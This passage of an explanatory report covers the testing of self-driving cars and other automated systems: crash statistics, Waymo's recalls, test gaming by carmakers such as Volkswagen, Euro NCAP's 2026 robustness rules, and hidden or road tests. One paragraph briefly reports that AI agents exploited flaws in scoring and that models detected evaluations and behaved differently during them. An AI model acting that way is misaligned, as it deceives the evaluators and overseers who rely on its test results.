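Buses, cones and posts are common on roads, which fits the finding that over 90 percent of self-driving cars' crashes happened in ordinary conditions. Liu and colleagues attribute this finding to a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications* by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which compares crashes of autonomous and human-driven cars.

However, comparing the risk of different conditions requires knowing their share of driving as well as their share of crashes. Suppose ordinary conditions make up 99 percent of driving and 90 percent of crashes. Unusual conditions then account for 10 percent of crashes in 1 percent of driving, so a mile in them is 11 times as dangerous as an ordinary mile. If ordinary conditions made up 90 percent of both driving and crashes, the two kinds of mile would be equally dangerous. The finding is a good reason to test ordinary driving thoroughly,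 but it does not show that cars cope well with rare situations.

The 90 percent also includes crashes that other drivers cause, such as by rear-ending a robotaxi at a red light. It leaves out most of the failures described here because they did not involve a crash. Even if the car in Austin had hit a child on 12 January, a crash report could have listed clear weather, a dry road, daylight and no unusual conditions. Whether a situation counts as rare depends on how much detail the record contains.

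These cases give little support to the idea that freak events are the main problem. The closest to a freak event was on 4 July 2026, when a Waymo car drove over a lit firework and caught fire (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). The same weekend, other Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco. Tesla's driver-assistance system, which a person has to supervise, also has trouble with everyday driving. Its faults include speeding and misreading road signs (Woodard, 2026, *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*). But familiar conditions, such as a power failure and a large fleet, can still combine in ways that nobody tested.

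A car can also hit someone in a situation that tests do cover. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle is a standard track test, but whether this collision was a failure depends on details such as the car's speed and how soon the child became visible. An attentive human driver might also have hit the child, or might have slowed down earlier because of the school.

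### How well monitoring worked

The recall filings contain enough dates to compare three of Waymo's repairs:

| Fault | First incident in the filing | First repair | A later incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | 22 September 2025 | New software, 5–17 November | 12 January 2026 |
| Entering floodwater | 20 April 2026 | Limits on operation, same day | 20 May |
| Entering freeway roadworks | 11 April 2026 | Freeway limits, then better handling of closures, after 20 April | 18 May |

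Waymo's own monitoring detected the school-bus fault reasonably well. It picked up the first known incident, and by October engineers were analysing a rise in similar ones. Because Waymo owns the cars, it could update all of them in 12 days without dealer visits. But 44 days passed between the first known incident and the first updated car. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported for the fleet, Waymo's cars drove nearly 13 million miles in that time.

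NHTSA learned from the media that a Waymo vehicle had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened the agency's investigation in October, lists one media report and none from the manufacturer. Companies have to report crashes, but this car had not hit anything. NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, given how far the fleet had driven.

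School Transportation News reports that Austin's evidence came from cameras the district had installed on all 519 of its buses in 2024. A district without cameras could have had as many violations and known of almost none. The public learned of the Tesla incident because a passenger happened to be filming. Monitoring by outsiders therefore works best for faults that somebody can see and has a reason to record.

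Waymo's response also varied by fault. It restricted driving within hours of the April flood, but refused when Austin ISD asked it to stop operating while children travel to and from school. A district official complained to The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". An update can correct every car at once, but until it arrives, a citation to one car does not change how the others drive.

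The first repair was too narrow in all three cases. The school-bus update corrected one reason for driving on but could not prevent a remote assistant's wrong answer. The flood restrictions did not cover a storm that arrived before its warning, and better handling of known closures did not stop cars from driving between cones. A company that checks a repair by replaying the original incidents is running another fixed test. It also needs to vary those incidents, for example by changing the junction, the traffic and the assistant's answer, before it can expect the repair to work in other conditions.

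### Missing rates and invisible successes

Case reports do not show how often a failure happens, because they seldom include the occasions when the car did well. Austin's 1.5 violations a week would be a failure rate of 3 percent if Waymo's cars met 50 stopped school buses a week, but 0.03 percent if they met 5,000. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed to calculate the rate. Judging Waymo's cars fairly would also require the rate for human drivers. Five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January, which suggests that the human rate is not zero.

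Publicity about a failure is a poor guide to how often such failures happen. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and dragged the person about 20 feet, which Liu and colleagues cite as an example of an incident that damaged public trust. The incident showed that such a failure was possible, but not that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than Waymo's or than human drivers.

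The cases also do not show how many failures testing prevented, because a fault that engineers find in a simulator and fix before release does not lead to a recall, and a car that does too badly in tests to be released never fails on the road. The same five known failures could remain whether tests caught five serious faults or 5,000.

Companies could publish how many serious faults they found before each release and how many appeared afterwards. If they found 90 in testing and another 10 appeared in use, testing caught at most 90 percent, because some faults may still be undiscovered. A company that tests more carefully may find more faults before release, so a high count would not by itself mean that its software was worse.

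## Gaming of tests and ways to prevent it

Developers who know a test in advance can raise a system's score without making the system safer. They can tune the system to the exact test conditions, build it to recognise a test in progress, or keep adjusting it until one version does well on a familiar benchmark. A system that learns can also get a good score through a shortcut its developers never intended.

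### Tuning to known conditions

Palao, who manages driver-assistance testing at Euro NCAP, says in Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up* that some carmakers tuned their systems to do well in its tests "and not in real-world situations", while others took a thorough approach and optimised for the road. In *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing*, Smy reports that Euro NCAP's secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, told reporters that engineers paid to deliver five stars will optimise for five stars, which he called the downside of Euro NCAP.

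Neither man named a carmaker or gave figures, so their statements are evidence that narrow tuning happens but not of how common it is. Both were explaining why Euro NCAP needed new rules, but they were also admitting a weakness in their own programme, which makes them more believable.

IIHS has measured a case of gaming with its small-overlap test, in which a front corner of the car hits a barrier. From 2012 the barrier was always on the driver's side, and by 2016 thirteen manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models in response. IIHS then ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned a good rating. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one would have earned a good rating on that side, while three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

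The 2015 Toyota RAV4 was the only car rated poor. Its structure gave way by up to 13 inches more on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and its door came open. In the Nissan Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. Both cars looked different on the two sides once engineers removed the bumper covers. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also gave way substantially more on the passenger's side, so inspection alone would not have revealed the weakness in every car. Mueller and Nolan (2016), who reported these results in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, attribute the lower ratings mainly to this weaker structure.

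IIHS also ran its older moderate-overlap test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, and both did well. Other countries, where people drive on the left, run that test on the side where American passengers sit. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and not routinely on both sides. The RAV4 was strong on both sides in the moderate-overlap test but weak on one side in the small-overlap test. Two cars are a very small sample, but this pattern is hard to explain unless the tests influenced the cars' design.

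Carmakers that improved only the driver's side were not cheating, because IIHS had encouraged them to fix that side first if it let them improve more models quickly. Every car has a driver, and many trips have no passenger. But buyers could not tell from a good rating that it covered only the driver's seat.

### Recognising the test

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 had the software. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

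Volkswagen's cars passed the laboratory test every time. A thousand more passes would have tightened the statistical bound on their failure rate in the laboratory, but that bound would not have applied to the road. A different test might have exposed the cars immediately. CCJ's *EPA could have caught Volkswagen early on* reports that the software would not have passed the test the EPA already used for heavy diesel engines. The EPA had concentrated its more thorough tests on lorries.

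Systems that learn can develop ways of gaming tests that nobody programmed. AI developers and outside evaluators have reported software agents that exploited flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, and models that sometimes detected an evaluation and behaved differently during it. A pass by a system that does either is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

### Reusing one benchmark

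A developer can also overfit to a test by accident. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a robot controller, all with a true success rate of 90 percent, and runs each one 50 times on the same benchmark. The scores will vary by chance, and the highest of the 20 will be about 97 percent on average. A team that publishes this score will overstate the controller's true success rate by about 7 percentage points.

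With 10,000 runs per version instead of 50, the best of the 20 would score only about 90.6 percent. Both figures assume that luck varies independently between versions. Versions that face identical test cases tend to pass and fail the same ones, which reduces the overstatement.

The original CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets each contain at least 10,000 images, which helps explain why Recht and colleagues found little sign that years of reuse had favored image classifiers that scored well by luck. The newest classifiers tended to lose the least accuracy on new images. A track test with three runs, or a robot benchmark with 50 runs per task, offers much less protection against choosing a system that was merely lucky.

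Training on a benchmark's contents can have a far larger effect, because the system can then memorise the answers. Researchers call this contamination when test material gets into the training data accidentally. In the robot benchmark LIBERO, training on the test tasks is part of the design, and some models with high scores failed completely when objects swapped places. That drop does not measure memorising alone, because the changed tasks also required different movements.

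Official test results can rarely be compared with use on the road over several years. The best such figures are for cars' carbon dioxide emissions, though these are unrelated to automated driving. The European Union introduced a new laboratory test, the WLTP, to replace an unrealistic older one. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official values with the fuel consumption German drivers reported for more than 160,000 cars. The gap grew from about 8 percent in 2018 to 14.1 percent in 2022 (ICCT, 2024).

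Over the same period, official emissions fell by 7.3 percent, but emissions on the road fell by only 2.3 percent (Clean Energy Wire, 2024). Roughly a third of the official improvement therefore appeared on the road. Carmakers could have produced the rest without breaking any rule, because a manufacturer that works with one test procedure for years learns which changes lower emissions in that test. Some of the gap may also come from changes in how people drive or in which drivers report their fuel use.

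### Telling gaming from improvement

A rising score may mean that the product got better, that the developer tuned it to the test, or both. To find out, a tester can compare the gain on the known test with the gain on a variant the developer has never seen.

Suppose two companies make delivery robots that must stop for a pedestrian dummy. The known test uses one dummy in one coat, walking at one speed. The undisclosed variant changes the coat, the speed and the starting point. Both robots begin with the same scores, and each company then releases an update.

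| Version | Known test | Undisclosed variant |
|---|---|---|
| Both robots before the update | 70% | 60% |
| Company A's robot after it | 95% | 84% |
| Company B's robot after it | 95% | 62% |

Both robots gained 25 points on the known test. On the variant, Company A's robot gained 24 points, so 96 percent of its improvement carried over, while Company B's gained 2 points, or 8 percent. Anyone who saw only the public scores would rate the two updates equally.

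The tester also needs the scores from before the update. Company A's robot now scores 11 points lower on the variant than on the known test, but the gap was already 10 points before the update, so it is not in itself a sign of gaming. A drop on a new test is also weak evidence of gaming, because the new test may be harder.

The comparison also requires a fair number of runs. With 200 independent runs behind each figure in the table, the margin of error on a gain in the variant is about 9 or 10 points, which is small enough to separate the two companies. With 20 runs per figure, the margin is nearly 30 points, and company A's gain of 24 points would be indistinguishable from company B's gain of 2.

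Measured this way, the gain in image classification carried over completely, since each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. For carbon dioxide, 32 percent of the gain carried over (2.3 ÷ 7.3). The share can't be calculated for the SUVs IIHS tested because there are no passenger-side results from before the makers strengthened the driver's side.

A low share does not prove bad intent. Company B's engineers may have been fixing a real fault that appeared only with that coat at that speed. Their intent makes little difference to a buyer, because the robot is hardly any better at stopping for other people.

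### The case for tuning to a test

Rating bodies want carmakers to design cars to do well in their tests. IIHS's *About our tests* notes that most vehicles were rated poor or marginal when its moderate-overlap test began in 1995, and that every vehicle now earns a good rating in that original version. Makers achieved this by building stronger passenger compartments and better airbags, and drivers of good-rated cars die less often in head-on crashes. Makers also improved their vehicles in response to the roof test, using stronger steel and reinforcing the points where roofs usually failed. IIHS (2025) estimates that the risk of death or serious injury in a rollover is 34 percent lower in vehicles with a good roof rating than in those with a poor one.

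These carmakers were certainly tuning their cars to the test. The test still worked because the easiest way to do well was to build a car that protected people. A maker can't easily strengthen a roof for the test machine without also strengthening it for a real crash. Similarly, robot makers in NIST's throwing test had to build robots that survived a throw.

The incentive to score well on a test doesn't extend to anything the test leaves out. Back-seat protection lagged behind front-seat protection for this reason, and in newer vehicles belted adults have a higher risk of fatal injury in the back seat than in the front, according to IIHS.

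The defence is weaker for automatic emergency braking (AEB). A maker could get a good score at little cost with software that responds to features that a dummy has and a person lacks, or only to the speeds in the protocol. IIHS says the real-world value of a good grade in its current AEB rating "has yet to be documented". Tuning to these tests may still have saved lives, since AEB in general prevents many crashes.

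### Euro NCAP's 2026 rules

Euro NCAP has tried to keep the benefits of a published test while making it less worthwhile to tune cars narrowly to it. In its tests of frontal collisions and lane departures, about 80 percent of the score now comes from a standard range of conditions, 10 percent from an extended range with higher speeds or more awkward points of impact, and 10 percent from robustness layers, which are small changes to a standard test.

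The standard and extended ranges are themselves much wider than before. Palao and colleagues give the example of a car following another that brakes. The old test had one combination of speeds, one point of impact, two following distances and two rates of braking, for a total of four cases. The new one has eleven combinations of speeds and seven points of impact, for up to 77 cases before any robustness layer is added.

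No laboratory could drive all of these cases for every car, so the manufacturer still predicts the results and the laboratory checks a few. Euro NCAP picks three to five cases at random from the standard range, depending on the scenario, and two from the extended range. As before, it leaves out any case the manufacturer predicted as red.

The penalty for wrong predictions depends on the evidence behind them. A manufacturer may simply claim a result without evidence, or back it with simulations that meet Euro NCAP's criteria. With three checks in the standard range, the scores are:

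| Checks passed | Share of predicted score kept, plain claim | Share kept, accepted simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 67% |
| 1 of 3 | 0% | 33% |
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% |

Whether exaggeration pays is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a car would earn full marks in 80 percent of the standard cases and nothing in the rest. An honest manufacturer would score 80 percent. A dishonest one claims full marks everywhere. Three random checks all land on good cases 51 percent of the time, exactly one lands on a bad case 38 percent of the time, and two or three do so 10 percent of the time. With a plain claim, the average score is

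0.51 × 100 + 0.38 × 67 + 0.10 × 0 ≈ 77 percent

so the exaggeration loses about 3 points on average. Claiming full marks for cases that would have earned three quarters is a much worse bet, since there is less to gain and a failed check costs the same. With accepted simulations, the average in the first example comes to exactly 80 percent. The lie then neither gains nor loses, and the deterrent has to come from Euro NCAP's checks on the simulations themselves. These sums leave out the repeat runs that a manufacturer can pay for after a failed check.

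### How the robustness layers work

Euro NCAP divides the layers into two groups. The first covers decision and control, such as a pedestrian who walks faster or starts closer to the road. In one of its layers, a human driver takes over from the steering robot four seconds before the expected impact, then holds the car steady while looking away, for instance at a phone. The second group covers perception, such as rain, low sun, roadside clutter or a target of a different colour.

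For each scenario, Euro NCAP draws one decision-and-control layer from those the manufacturer has claimed, and the laboratory runs the standard checks with it in place. If the car does worse than predicted, the layer fails for that scenario and the laboratory repeats the check without it. A layer that fails in two scenarios with the same kind of road user, such as pedestrians, fails in all of them. A car earns robustness points in a scenario only if it scores at least half the standard points, so a manufacturer cannot use robustness to make up for a poor basic system.

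The deterrent is weaker here than in the standard range. Ten layers apply to the test with an adult walking out from the kerb, counting its day and night versions together, and Euro NCAP can draw four of them. Suppose a car can handle two of those four, but its maker claims it can handle all four. A single draw has an even chance of exposing one of the false claims. As the protocol reads, the maker then loses that layer's share, a tenth of the robustness points or about 1 percent of the scenario's score, and keeps the credit for the other false claim unless that layer fails in two other pedestrian scenarios.

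The other six layers in that test are about perception, and Euro NCAP judges them mainly on data the manufacturer collected on real roads. About 6 percent of the scenario's score therefore depends on the manufacturer's own evidence. Euro NCAP can order a track check for two of the six, roadside clutter and glare from another car's headlamps, but does not routinely do so.

Relying on the manufacturer for evidence about perception is awkward because the effects of small changes are hardest to predict there. A company that searches its own recordings for proof that its system works in fog also has an incentive to stop looking once it has found some. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that the programme is "not fully independent" in this respect and call the arrangement transitional. They justify it on the practical grounds that a laboratory cannot arrange for fog or a low sun on the day of the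 test.

Makers can also read most of the variations in advance. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists 13 layouts of clutter for its crossing-pedestrian tests, including four bollards, two parked bicycles and a litter bin. It gives the thickness of each pole (7, 12 or 23 cm) and its distance from the dummy's path. A developer could rehearse all 13, which would probably produce a better system than rehearsing on an empty track. But because the test layouts are drawn from a known list, passing gives little evidence of how the system would handle a layout that isn't on it.

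The low weight given to robustness matters most, because a car with no robustness points but full marks in the standard and extended ranges would still get about 90 percent. Palao and colleagues accept that a car can earn a moderate to good rating with limited robustness, and expect the weight to rise in later versions. They wanted to give carmakers time to adapt and to see which variations laboratories could repeat reliably. The rules took effect only in January 2026, so there are no crash records yet to show whether they make cars safer.

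For 2029, van Ratingen wants to replace listed test points with what he calls a domain. Euro NCAP would announce only the limits, such as a minimum and maximum speed, and then "test whatever we think is interesting to test" between them. Carmakers could no longer tune their cars just for tests at 40 and 50 km/h, because Euro NCAP might test at 43.

### Hidden and random tests

A tester can also keep the conditions secret or draw them at random when the test begins. Mays, writing for the car-shopping site Cars.com, reports that in its roof test IIHS chose at random whether to press on the driver's or the passenger's side, so makers had to reinforce both. Makers knew the two possibilities, but secrecy was unnecessary because strengthening only one side would have left an even chance of failing. The small-overlap test had no such draw, and several makers strengthened only one side.

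After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests but wouldn't describe them. "They don't need to know," said Christopher Grundler, who ran the agency's vehicle emissions office, according to Good Morning America. Undisclosed tests are effective against software written to detect a known procedure, because the programmer doesn't know what the software should detect.

Benchmark organisers sometimes keep a hidden test set, which developers never see. Developers submit their software, and the organiser runs it on the hidden tests. All sides must trust the organiser, who must also pay for the computing or track time.

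Keeping tests secret or choosing them at random makes them less fair to manufacturers. A manufacturer that fails a secret test can't check whether the laboratory ran it properly or argue that its conditions were unreasonable. This is a serious obstacle to using such tests in US legal standards, which must be specific and objective. Rating bodies have more freedom because participation is voluntary.

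If each car gets its own random draw, luck also affects the result. Two identical cars that each cope with 80 percent of conditions could get different marks from five random checks, because each has a 33 percent chance of passing all five and a 20 percent chance of passing exactly three. Giving every car the same secret conditions removes that luck, but the first maker tested may learn the conditions, and competitors may hear of them. One compromise is to use a secret set for a year, publish it so that outsiders can examine it, and then write a new one.

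### Limiting feedback

The answers to a hidden test set stay hidden only if developers can't work them out from their scores. Imagine a benchmark in which software must say whether a pedestrian is present in each of 1,000 road scenes. The organiser lets developers submit as often as they like and reports the exact score. A developer could change the answer for one scene and resubmit. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. By repeating this for every scene, the developer would know all the answers after 1,001 submissions, without making the software any better at detecting pedestrians.

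Rounding the score to the nearest whole percent slows a developer who is finding the correct answers by changing one at a time and checking the score, because a single changed answer usually will not affect the rounded score. It does not stop the developer, though. Once the score is close to a rounding boundary, a single answer can change the rounded score, and the developer can continue from there.

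Limiting the number of attempts is more reliable. In the earlier example of equally good controllers with 50 runs each, the best of 20 scored about 97 percent when the true rate was 90. If the organiser had allowed only three submissions, the best would have scored between 93 and 94 percent, about half the overstatement. An organiser can remove the overstatement by letting developers use one hidden test set to choose their best version, then scoring only that version, once, on a second hidden set.

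Hiding the details of tests considerably hinders safety work. An engineer who learns only that the car failed 4 tests out of 50 does not know whether to work on the brakes or the camera. If the car hit a test dummy in a way that could happen on the road, the tester should tell the maker exactly how. The tester can release the details of failures and remove those cases from the hidden set, but then has to keep writing new ones.

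### Replacing tests

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has retired tests because nearly every car did well in them, including its first frontal crash test, used from 1995 to 2024, and its first automatic emergency braking rating, used for nine years.

A good replacement test starts with what the old test missed. Nearly every car earned a good rating for head restraints by 2022, but people in those cars still suffered neck injuries, and insurance claims showed that some models protected them better than others. Researchers tested seats from 36 recent models at three impact speeds and looked for measurements that correlated with higher injury claims (IIHS, 2026). They built a new test around those measurements, and only 4 of the first 18 small SUVs tested earned a good rating.

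This method chooses a test by how well it predicts claims. Few developers of tests for automated systems can use it, because it requires many models with long claims records. With 36 seats and many possible measurements, some measurements will match the claims by chance, so the new rating still needs to be checked against later injuries.

The small-overlap test shows how quickly automakers respond when a test is expanded. IIHS said in June 2016 that it might start rating the passenger's side, and did so in 2017. None of the first midsize cars it tested had a poor or marginal structure on that side, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). The remaining problem was head protection from airbags and belts. In a later round, five of seven small SUVs earned a good passenger-side rating, compared with one of seven in 2016, according to Safe Home Alabama's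 *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. The ratings improved, but the comparison is rough because the groups contained different models.

Regulators have to keep replacing tests, because makers start learning each new one as soon as it appears. Rinnovabili, citing ICCT figures, reports that Europe's switch to a new laboratory test cut the gap between official and real carbon dioxide emissions from 32.7 percent to 7.7 percent, but that the gap had nearly doubled four years later. The new test was still clearly better than the old one, but a regulator who checked it only in its first year would have overestimated how well it worked.

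Each change to a test also makes earlier ratings hard to compare with later ones. A good rating for head restraints in 2021 does not mean the same thing as one in 2026, and IIHS issued none for more than three years in between. Makers have to pay for redesigns, and researchers who want to compare ratings with crashes must start collecting data again.

### Unannounced tests on the road

The most direct way to counter software that recognises a test is to measure the product in ordinary use. In September 2015, EPA told carmakers it would add road tests in conditions drivers could reasonably expect to meet (Daly and Krisher, 2015). It also planned spot checks on cars people already owned. The agency warned that approvals might take longer, according to Gardner Business Media's *EPA Vows Tighter Emission Testing, More Spot-Checks*.

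Europe also began testing diesel cars in real driving, and there is good evidence that this helped. Researchers measured the exhaust of passing cars with roadside instruments across Europe from 2013 to 2023. For a long time, new diesel cars emitted more nitrogen oxides than older ones, even though the legal limits had become stricter. TU Dresden (2025) credits the change to real-driving tests with bringing emissions into line with the requirements. The roadside measurements are separate from the approval tests, so carmakers could not have produced the improvement by tuning cars to the approval route. But the scandal also put pressure on carmakers and probably contributed to the improvement.

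Euro NCAP plans to extend its road tests from speed-limit recognition to other driver-assistance systems in 2029, with long drives in varied conditions. These drives will be harder to repeat than track tests because two cars on the same route will meet different traffic and weather. Small differences in their scores will therefore be weak evidence that one car's systems are better.

Road tests also suit some functions much better than others. An engine emits exhaust on every trip, and a car passes speed signs all day, so an ordinary drive provides plenty of measurements. But a car may cover thousands of kilometres without needing to brake for a pedestrian who steps into its path, and testers cannot stage that emergency with a real person. A road test can, however, reveal false braking, which many track tests do not check for.

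Driverless taxis are easier to test unannounced than private cars, because an inspector can book one like any other customer. The inspector could choose a route past a school at closing time or through known roadworks, and the company would have no reason to treat the trip differently. A few hundred such rides would be too few to measure the risk of fatal crashes, but they could reveal a fault that occurs at one in fifty stopped school buses.
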